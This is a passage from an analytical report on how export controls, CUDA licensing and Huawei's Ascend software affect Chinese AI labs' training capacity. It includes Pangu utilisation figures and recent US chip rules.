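The clause does not stop a lab from rewriting its own source code for a Huawei chip, because that doesn't require taking apart a compiled program. Moore Threads, a Chinese chip maker that offers a tool for converting CUDA code, said in 2024 that the clause did not affect it. The clause is a bigger problem for a company that has only someone else's compiled program. Running cuDNN itself on a Chinese chip, for instance, would also break the rule that limits the software to Nvidia hardware.

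The greater concern for a lab that keeps using Nvidia chips is that Nvidia may terminate the toolkit's licence agreement if it "decides to no longer provide the SDK in a country". Users must then stop using the software and destroy their copies, even if they have followed all the rules. The developers of vLLM and DeepSpeed cannot withdraw permission in this way because they publish their code under the Apache licence.

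Nvidia would have trouble enforcing its CUDA license agreement in China. The agreement sends disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, California, although Nvidia may seek injunctions elsewhere. In April 2026, China also issued regulations to counter what it considers improper foreign jurisdiction, which inno3 describes as a reaction to American and European measures. A Chinese court might therefore refuse to enforce an American order requiring a lab to delete CUDA.

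### How export rules treat CUDA

It is unsettled whether CUDA counts as published software, because anyone can download it for free but users may not freely redistribute it. Nvidia's agreement describes the toolkit as subject to US export laws and requires users to confirm that American law does not prohibit them from receiving it. This wording does not settle the question, since Nvidia could have included it as a precaution, but a lab on the Entity List would still take a legal risk by accepting the agreement.

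Unlisted Chinese labs are less exposed. BIS's restrictions on supplies for supercomputers in China cover chips, computers and their components, not programs like CUDA.

If BIS did require licences for CUDA, a licence exception might reduce the effect. eCFR's *§ 740.13 Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* allows companies to send the minimum compiled software needed to operate legally exported equipment. The driver would probably qualify. The case for cuDNN is weaker, because a chip can run without it, though more slowly.

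The exception also covers bug fixes for customers who already have the software, as long as the fixes add no new functions. New CUDA releases usually combine the two, so Nvidia might have to prepare separate versions for China. Smuggled chips would not qualify because they were not exported legally. BIS could also rule out the exception when it wrote the new restriction, and listed labs normally could not use it.

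### A cluster without updates

If Nvidia stopped supplying software to China tomorrow, StepFun's 4,096-chip cluster could still train models, because Nvidia's toolkit runs without needing permission from an Nvidia server each time. Nvidia also lets customers with perpetual licences for some of its paid software keep using the last supported version after their support ends (Nvidia, 2025).

Problems would build up over the following months, because engineers would get no official fixes for new security flaws in the closed software and no help from Nvidia with faults in it. They could adapt the open driver modules to newer versions of Linux, but would have to keep them on the same driver release as the closed part.

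Each PyTorch release supports only a limited range of CUDA versions. A lab stuck on an old CUDA version could compile new PyTorch releases itself for a while, but eventually it would have to stay on an old release or maintain its own patches for newer ones.

New chips would be the hardest part, because a lab that bought a later generation of Nvidia hardware would also need newer software. An old compiler cannot produce instructions for a chip it was not built to support, and an old driver may not recognise the chip at all.

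A Chinese developer cut off from CUDA could probably still get it unofficially. Nvidia offers CUDA as a free download, so a subsidiary or friend abroad could fetch a new release and send it to China, even if the licence forbade it. Nvidia has little reason to withdraw CUDA voluntarily, since the software helps it sell chips. The US government would have to force a cut-off, and a thorough one would mean blocking a very common download.

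### Four products that users lost

US restrictions have led companies to withdraw four well-known closed products from foreign users, in two cases for years and in two for weeks.

| Product | Who lost it | When it began | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's mobile services | Huawei, for new phones | May 2019 | Still missing |
| MATLAB, a program for engineering calculations | Harbin Institute of Technology | June 2020 | No announced end |
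| Chip-design software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | Customers in China | Late May 2025 | 2 July 2025 |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All users | 12 June 2026 | Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026 |

Google stopped providing its services for new Huawei phones after BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. Huawei could still use Android, which is open source, but not the Play Store, Google Maps or the background services that many apps rely on. This barely mattered in China, where Google's services were already blocked, but it made the phones much less attractive abroad. Huawei built its own app store and services, and later its own operating system. The effect on its sales is hard to separate from that of the 2020 chip restrictions.

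Huawei could use Android without Google's closed services because they ran on top of it. An AI lab with Nvidia chips cannot simply leave out CUDA, because it sits below PyTorch.

In June 2020 the American company MathWorks ended Harbin Institute of Technology's access to MATLAB under the university's licence. The US had just put the university, which has close ties to China's defence industry, on the Entity List. Students and staff could do much of their work in Python or in Octave, a free program that runs many MATLAB scripts. Simulink, MathWorks' tool for modelling systems such as aircraft controls, was harder to replace. The loss encouraged Chinese developers to build domestic competitors.

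In late May 2025 BIS sent letters to the three main suppliers of chip-design software, requiring export licences for sales to any customer in China. Chip designers use these programs to lay out billions of transistors and check a design before a factory makes it. Synopsys told its staff in China to stop taking new orders and withdrew its financial forecasts. Chinese engineers could generally keep using tools they had already installed until their licence keys expired, but they lost updates and support. The US lifted the restrictions on 2 July as part of a trade agreement in which China promised to speed up exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

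Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US. The company shut the models off for everyone to make sure it complied. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and argued that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could do the same things.

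The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" in late June, according to Fortune (2026). DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions after the company agreed to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

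Chinese labs lost little directly, because Anthropic does not offer its models in China. Some benefited. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reported that shares in Z.ai rose by more than 30% the following Monday. The company had also just released GLM-5.2, so the order was not the only possible cause. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge* reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period preceded the order, so the figures are weak evidence of its effect.

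In all four cases the supplier could enforce the restriction because it controlled something its users needed, and it acted within days or hours. The damage came fastest when the product depended on the supplier's servers or permission. Anthropic controlled the machines its models ran on, so customers lost access immediately. MATLAB stopped working when MathWorks withdrew the university's licence. But Chinese chip designers kept the tools they had already installed, as labs would keep their installed copies of CUDA.

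The restrictions on individual organisations lasted for years, while those on whole countries or on all foreigners ended within weeks. American companies lost far more money under the broad restrictions, and Washington could trade away the chip-design controls in negotiations. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the government restricted Anthropic's models over security, not trade. But the cases suggest that a nationwide ban on CUDA would be more likely to end quickly than a ban on supplying one listed lab.

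### The threat to control "critical software"

On 10 October 2025, a day after China tightened its export controls on rare earths, President Trump threatened restrictions much broader than those on chip design. He said that from 1 November the US would impose export controls on "any and all critical software" and add a 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

He did not define "critical software". CUDA and chip-design tools were obvious candidates, and the phrase could also have covered the operating systems and databases that Chinese companies buy from American firms. A restriction on such software would not have affected PyTorch unless BIS had also changed the exemption for published software.

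The controls were due on 1 November but never took effect. Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, and China agreed to suspend its new rare-earth rules for a year. The US dropped the planned tariff and suspended the Affiliates Rule. As in the spring, China had restricted rare earths first, and the US had responded by targeting closed software, then backed down when China eased its limits. This pattern makes a long nationwide cut-off less likely, but it also means CUDA could become part of a trade dispute that has nothing to do with AI.

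### How far Huawei has opened CANN

American officials cannot order Huawei to withdraw CANN, its counterpart to CUDA. But a lab that moves to Ascend chips depends on Huawei instead and cannot repair or improve the parts that Huawei keeps closed.

Huawei announced on 5 August 2025 that it would make CANN open source. China Daily's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025) called this a "full open-source release", but Huawei had not yet released much of the code. In September, Huawei set a deadline of 31 December and limited the commitment to the existing designs of its 910B and 910C chips, according to The Digital Insider's *Huawei details open-source AI development roadmap at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025).

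Huawei's *Ascend* (2025) gives a more detailed schedule. By late September the company would publish on GitCode all of CANN's operators, ready-made routines that correspond roughly to those in cuDNN. In December it would add Ascend C, the language for writing new kernels, and GE, which optimises a whole model before it runs. Huawei also set up a technical steering committee and promised outside developers computing power and 30,000 development boards a year.

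Huawei made a smaller promise about the compiler. *Huawei's Open-Source AI Push at Huawei Connect 2025* describes a plan to open only the interfaces to the compiler and to the virtual instruction set, the layer between the compiler and the chip's own instructions. Outside developers would know how to send programs to the compiler but couldn't see or change its code.

Huawei went further in August 2026, when it published AscendNPU IR, the foundation of its BiSheng compiler, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* (2026). BiSheng translates a program into this form before producing instructions for the chip. The release brings the compiler, the most important closed part of CANN, closer to being open, but does not include all of it.

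The opened operators could still be useful. If an operation runs slowly on Ascend, a lab's engineers can now read the code and rewrite it, whereas cuDNN's licence forbids reverse-engineering the library. Chinese universities can also help improve CANN, as can rival companies if they are willing to help a competitor.

Triton-Ascend, which Huawei released alongside AscendNPU IR, is aimed at developers used to Nvidia chips. Triton is an open-source language that Philippe Tillet began as a doctoral student at Harvard and OpenAI later developed. PyTorch's compiler uses it to generate kernels. Developers can write a kernel in Triton instead of CUDA and compile it for different chips, although they often have to tune it again for speed. Huawei also planned for its next chips to support SIMT, CUDA's programming style, in which many small threads run the same code on different data. Engineers could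 then adapt their CUDA source code for Ascend with fewer changes, without breaking Nvidia's rule against translating compiled programs.

Huawei's own compiler, AscendNPU IR, still builds on foreign work. It uses MLIR, a set of tools for building compilers that Google engineers started and the international LLVM project now maintains. MLIR is open source, so Huawei could fork it if it lost access to the project.

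## Whether Chinese frameworks weaken chip controls

American chip controls limit how many fast chips Chinese labs can buy. Better software can make up for part of the shortage by getting more training out of each chip. Replacing PyTorch with a Chinese framework does little to help with this. Software that makes Huawei's Ascend chips run well helps more, and in the two best-documented Ascend training runs, Huawei's engineers built that software by adapting an American open-source library.

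### The arithmetic of a chip shortage

A rough formula gives the amount of training a lab can do:

*useful training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × time*

Peak speed is how fast a chip could calculate if it never had to wait. During a real run, the chip often waits for data from its memory, results from other chips, or instructions from the server's main processor. The share of peak, which engineers call model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), is the fraction of peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic.

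Export controls affect the first two terms by limiting how many advanced chips a Chinese lab can get and how fast those chips are. Software mainly affects the third. A lab can also train for longer, but then it releases its model later than its competitors.

In a hypothetical example, a lab has 1,000 chips and reaches 20% of their peak speed. Improving its software to reach 35% is worth as much as having 1,750 chips at 20%. A rival with 4,000 of the same chips, still at 20%, does more than twice as much training. The smaller lab would need to reach 80% to catch up, or an impossible 140% if the rival also improved to 35%.

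The most that better software can add depends on how much of its chips' peak performance a lab already uses. A lab at 20% could in theory gain fivefold, while a lab at 50% could only double its output. Actual gains would be smaller because real runs stay well below 100%. The better Huawei's software already is, the less further improvement can make up for missing chips.

The network between chips, as well as software, affects the share of peak performance they reach, because it helps determine how long each chip sits idle. Hardware sets the peak itself. The analyst Doug O'Laughlin has described Nvidia's position as a "three-headed hydra" of hardware, networking and software, according to ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*.

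### Replacing PyTorch and replacing Nvidia

Switching to a Chinese framework can make a lab less dependent on American software without making it less dependent on American chips. Suppose StepFun moved its 4,096 Nvidia H800 chips from PyTorch to Baidu's PaddlePaddle. It would no longer have to worry about who controls PyTorch, but its chips would have the same peak speed, and PaddlePaddle would still need CUDA to run on them. StepFun would probably not achieve a larger share of that peak speed either, because its engineers have already tuned their PyTorch system and would have to redo much of that work.

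Software that lets a lab train on Ascend chips loosens the limit set by chip controls, because it increases the number of chips the lab can use. MindSpore is one example. Huawei designed it with Ascend in mind, although it can also run on Nvidia chips. PaddlePaddle could play a similar role for Baidu, which also designs AI chips.

A lab can also keep using PyTorch on Huawei's Ascend chips through Huawei's "npu" package. Another Huawei library, MindSpeed, adapts Nvidia's Megatron-LM for the same chips. An adapter weakens chip controls as much as a new framework would if the chips reach the same share of their peak performance with either, but the lab remains exposed to changes in PyTorch.

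### Huawei's results with its Pangu models

The most detailed public measurements come from Huawei's Pangu team, which trained two large language models on Ascend chips and reported the results in *Pangu Ultra* (2025) and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). The team used Megatron with MindSpeed for both models, and credited these rather than MindSpore.

| Model | Design | Ascend chips | Share of peak before tuning | Share of peak after tuning |
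|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Dense, 135 billion parameters | 8,192 | About 43% | Over 52% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Mixture of experts, 718 billion parameters | About 4,000 before, 6,000 after | 18.9% | 30.0% |

A dense model uses every parameter on every piece of text, so the work is regular and easy to spread evenly. Pangu Ultra's 43% starting point already reflected some tuning. The team used pipeline parallelism with eight blocks of layers, and some groups of chips stood idle while waiting for others. The engineers cut this idle time from about 30% to 7% by giving each chip several smaller blocks from different parts of the model. Most of the later gains came from fusing separate operations into single kernels, such as one that exchanges data with other chips while it multiplies matrices. Going from 43% to 52% was equivalent to adding about 1,700 chips.

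The mixture-of-experts model was harder because its experts sat on different chips and the traffic between them changed constantly. The team raised the share from 18.9% to 30.0%. The two largest gains, about 16% each, came from keeping fewer intermediate results in the chips' memory and reducing the time the chips spent waiting for the server's main processor.

The team's speed measurements also provide a check on the formula. The untuned system processed 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 chips, and the tuned system processed 1.46 million on about 6,000 chips, making it 2.4 times as fast. The additional chips explain a factor of 1.5 and the higher share of peak explains a factor of about 1.6, which multiply to 2.4.

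Huawei achieved part of this result by choosing a model design that suited the chip. Before training, its engineers simulated about 10,000 designs, preferring matrix sizes that divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks Ascend's arithmetic unit handles. In the simulation, a design with 61 layers trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66. A lab that moved an existing model to Ascend without redesigning it might therefore reach a lower share of the chip's peak performance than Huawei did.

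These numbers are good evidence that software can greatly raise Ascend's output. They are weaker evidence of how Ascend compares with Nvidia, because Huawei sells the chips and took the measurements itself, and the team did not train the same models on Nvidia hardware. Huawei's engineers also know the chip better than any customer could.

### How DeepSeek and Z.ai have used Ascend

DeepSeek's first serious attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. Huawei sent engineers to help train the model, R2, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

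DeepSeek's later work has gone better, but it is hard to tell how much of it was training. It released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), DeepSeek put Nvidia and Ascend chips side by side for the first time in the technical report, and said that it had verified its method of spreading experts over many chips on both. This shows that one important technique works on Ascend, but not which chips did most of the training.

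Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model, while DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which relays a Reuters report. An unnamed senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite the export controls. Reuters could not learn how the official knew this, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. Both claims could be true, since DeepSeek could have used Huawei's Ascend chips for part of the training and Nvidia chips for the rest.

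A team that included Huawei then post-trained V4-Pro, the larger model, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* traces the claim to the Shenzhen city government. The work was a substantial test because the team adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters, but it did not show that Ascend could handle pre-training. Huawei had used eight times as many chips for Pangu Ultra.

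STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial news outlet, cited several people in the industry when it reported on 3 November that DeepSeek would train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, described the Ascend 950 as the planned core hardware. In early December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend for its customers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Running a model puts different demands on a chip from training one, so the code is only indirect evidence about V5.

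MindSpore's best-known user outside Huawei is Z.ai, which has more reason than most to avoid American suppliers because it is on the Entity List. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, an image generator, and said it had done all the training on Huawei servers with MindSpore. This shows that a lab can complete a training run without PyTorch or Nvidia chips. However, GLM-Image is much smaller than Z.ai's main language models, so it is weak evidence that MindSpore could be used to train those.

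### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Epoch measures output by the number of Nvidia H100s, a 2022 model, that would have the same peak speed. On this measure, Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much computing power. At the end of Epoch's uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei, the figure is 6%.

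These are estimates from a model of Huawei's supplies, not counts of finished chips. The main limit in the model is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Chinese companies have only begun to make HBM. Huawei has relied on smuggling and on a stockpile of foreign HBM that Chinese firms bought before the US restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

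| Chip | Epoch's estimate for 2026 | Where its memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that China can make in quantity |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM for 240,000, smuggled HBM for the rest |

Half of the year's chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for reading a user's prompt, a task that needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory speed. They are therefore not much use for large training runs. Epoch calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, and these affect the estimates for the 910C and 950DT, the two chips better suited to training.

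At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

The gap in speed per chip is also growing. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two companies' published plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. It also found that Huawei's planned chip for 2026 would be weaker than the one before it. According to Epoch, this is probably because Huawei now depends more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with less advanced equipment than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which reportedly made many of the processors in the 910C. A smaller processor is less likely to contain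 a defect, so Huawei probably shrank the design to get more working chips.

More memory would not close the gap soon. Epoch estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. Even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12–18% of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the same research, concludes that Huawei will probably stay around four years behind until 2030.

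### Where the chip controls stand

The US loosened one part of its chip controls in January 2026 and tightened another in November. In January, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and slower chips to customers in China, and began deciding case by case. This followed President Trump's announcement in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

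BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions. The seller must show that American customers will not face delays, and may ship to China no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the US. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. The seller must also list any Chinese companies that will use them remotely. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for faster chips, and for any covered chips going to Chinese companies' data centres abroad.

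The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, about twice that of the Ascend 950DT. A licence for 160,000 H200s would therefore add as much peak speed as all the 950DTs Huawei is estimated to make in 2026, and the H200s would come with Nvidia's mature software. The number of H200s that reach Chinese labs depends on the licences BIS grants and the orders Chinese companies place. Companies on the Entity List cannot buy H200s under the rule, because it requires sellers to certify that no other restriction forbids the sale.

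The November rule limits Chinese labs' use of chips outside China. A Chinese lab could rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any, and BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop such arrangements from getting around the limits on shipments. The rule requires suppliers to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

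The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold. StepFun's cluster of 4,096 H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s, would have more than five times the threshold performance. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between several sites, because the rule adds together the performance of data centres that share computing work.

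Morrison Foerster notes that data centres already above the threshold had 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies. BIS had already confirmed in May 2026 that suppliers need a licence to sell such chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*.

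Neither rule restricts public code for Ascend, so neither does anything about the share of peak.

### The case that software erodes the controls

Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI companies pushed its chips hard, found what was slow, and gave Nvidia a reason to fix it. Epoch AI thinks the same cycle could start between Huawei and Chinese labs. Labs short of chips have a strong incentive to tune their code, and export controls give them a reason to do it on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei learns which operations are slow and what new models will need. Chinese labs may also share more than American ones, because they publish more of their work.

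DeepSeek's recent conduct fits this account. It gave Huawei access to V4 several weeks before the release so that Huawei could prepare its software, but did not offer American chip makers the same access. It also published its code for running V4.1 Flash, which let other Ascend users copy its improvements. The November rule could speed up the cycle by making it harder for labs to rent Nvidia chips abroad.

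Huawei is changing its chips to make the software easier to write. It gave up scarce chip space on the Ascend 950 to support SIMT, CUDA's programming style. The company also plans to connect up to 8,192 chips in one fast network, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia group. A mixture-of-experts model could spread its experts over many weak chips in such a network, so that each chip needs less memory and does less work. Whether this works depends a lot on software, which has to keep most traffic local because links between distant chips are slower.

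Software can affect performance even more in inference than in training. Epoch cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as many tokens per chip with SGLang as with vLLM. Labs also use such programs in the reinforcement learning stage of training, so a Chinese lab that ran this stage inefficiently on Ascend could gain far more from better software than the Pangu results imply.

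### The case that chips still set the limit

The gains Huawei has reported are small compared with the gap between its output and Nvidia's. If every Ascend chip made in 2026 improved by a factor of about 1.6, as the chips in the Pangu Ultra MoE run did, and Nvidia's software did not improve, Huawei's computing power would rise from just under 4% of Nvidia's to about 6%. Nvidia's software will probably improve too, and its customers can use many of the same techniques.

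Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* treats chip manufacturing and weak software as separate bottlenecks, so better software would not fix the manufacturing problem. Epoch thinks that comparing chips on paper overstates Huawei's performance, because Huawei's CANN software is years behind Nvidia's CUDA and its chips probably achieve less of their rated speed in use. Epoch expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and to accept the extra cost of Chinese ones when Western chips are hard to get.

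Comparing Huawei with all of Nvidia overstates the difficulty for any one lab. Replacing StepFun's 4,096 H800s would take about 8,200 950DTs if both clusters reached the same share of peak performance, or about 10,900 if the Nvidia cluster reached 40% and the Ascend cluster only 30%. Huawei could supply the larger number, which is a little over 3% of Epoch's estimate for 950DT production in 2026. The chip shortage matters more for the largest models, which need tens of thousands of the fastest chips, and for the number of labs that can train and serve models at the same time.

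Whether Huawei's software has weakened the controls depends on their purpose. It has barely weakened them if the aim is to keep China's total computing power far below America's. But if the aim is to stop a Chinese lab from training a strong model without Nvidia chips, the controls depend much more on Ascend's software being poor, and the Pangu results suggest that the controls are already failing. Pangu Ultra MoE scored about as well as DeepSeek's R1 on many of the tests Huawei published, and a lab needs only one working training method to repeat that kind of run.

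On current evidence, the number and speed of chips limit Chinese labs more than software does. But software determines whether a lab can use Huawei's chips at all, as DeepSeek found with R2.

### What would settle the disagreement

The most useful test would be to train the same model on an Nvidia cluster and an Ascend cluster with equal total peak speed, and have someone with no stake in either company measure both. The test would have to cover the whole run, including crashes and restarts, because the share of peak speed reached during a smooth hour can leave out days of lost work. The model should not have been designed for either chip.

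Suppose Nvidia chips reached 40% of peak performance in such a test. If Ascend chips reached 35%, matching Nvidia's percentage through better software would raise their output by only about a seventh, and the shortage of chips would explain nearly all of China's remaining disadvantage. If Ascend chips reached 15%, better software could more than double the useful output of every chip Huawei makes, and the argument that software will erode the controls would be much stronger.

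Knowing how many Ascend chips are used for training would also help. Epoch's production estimates do not cover who bought the chips or how they were used. Labs' chip choices are also evidence. If a lab that could buy H200s chose Ascend for its largest run, that would suggest the software had become good enough to make up for slower chips, unless Beijing had pressed the lab to buy Chinese chips.

DeepSeek's V5 may soon provide the best evidence. If DeepSeek published the number of Ascend chips, the length of the training run and the share of peak performance achieved, outsiders could fill in the whole formula for a leading lab's model. DeepSeek would also have to disclose whether it used Nvidia chips for any of the training, which it left unclear for V4.
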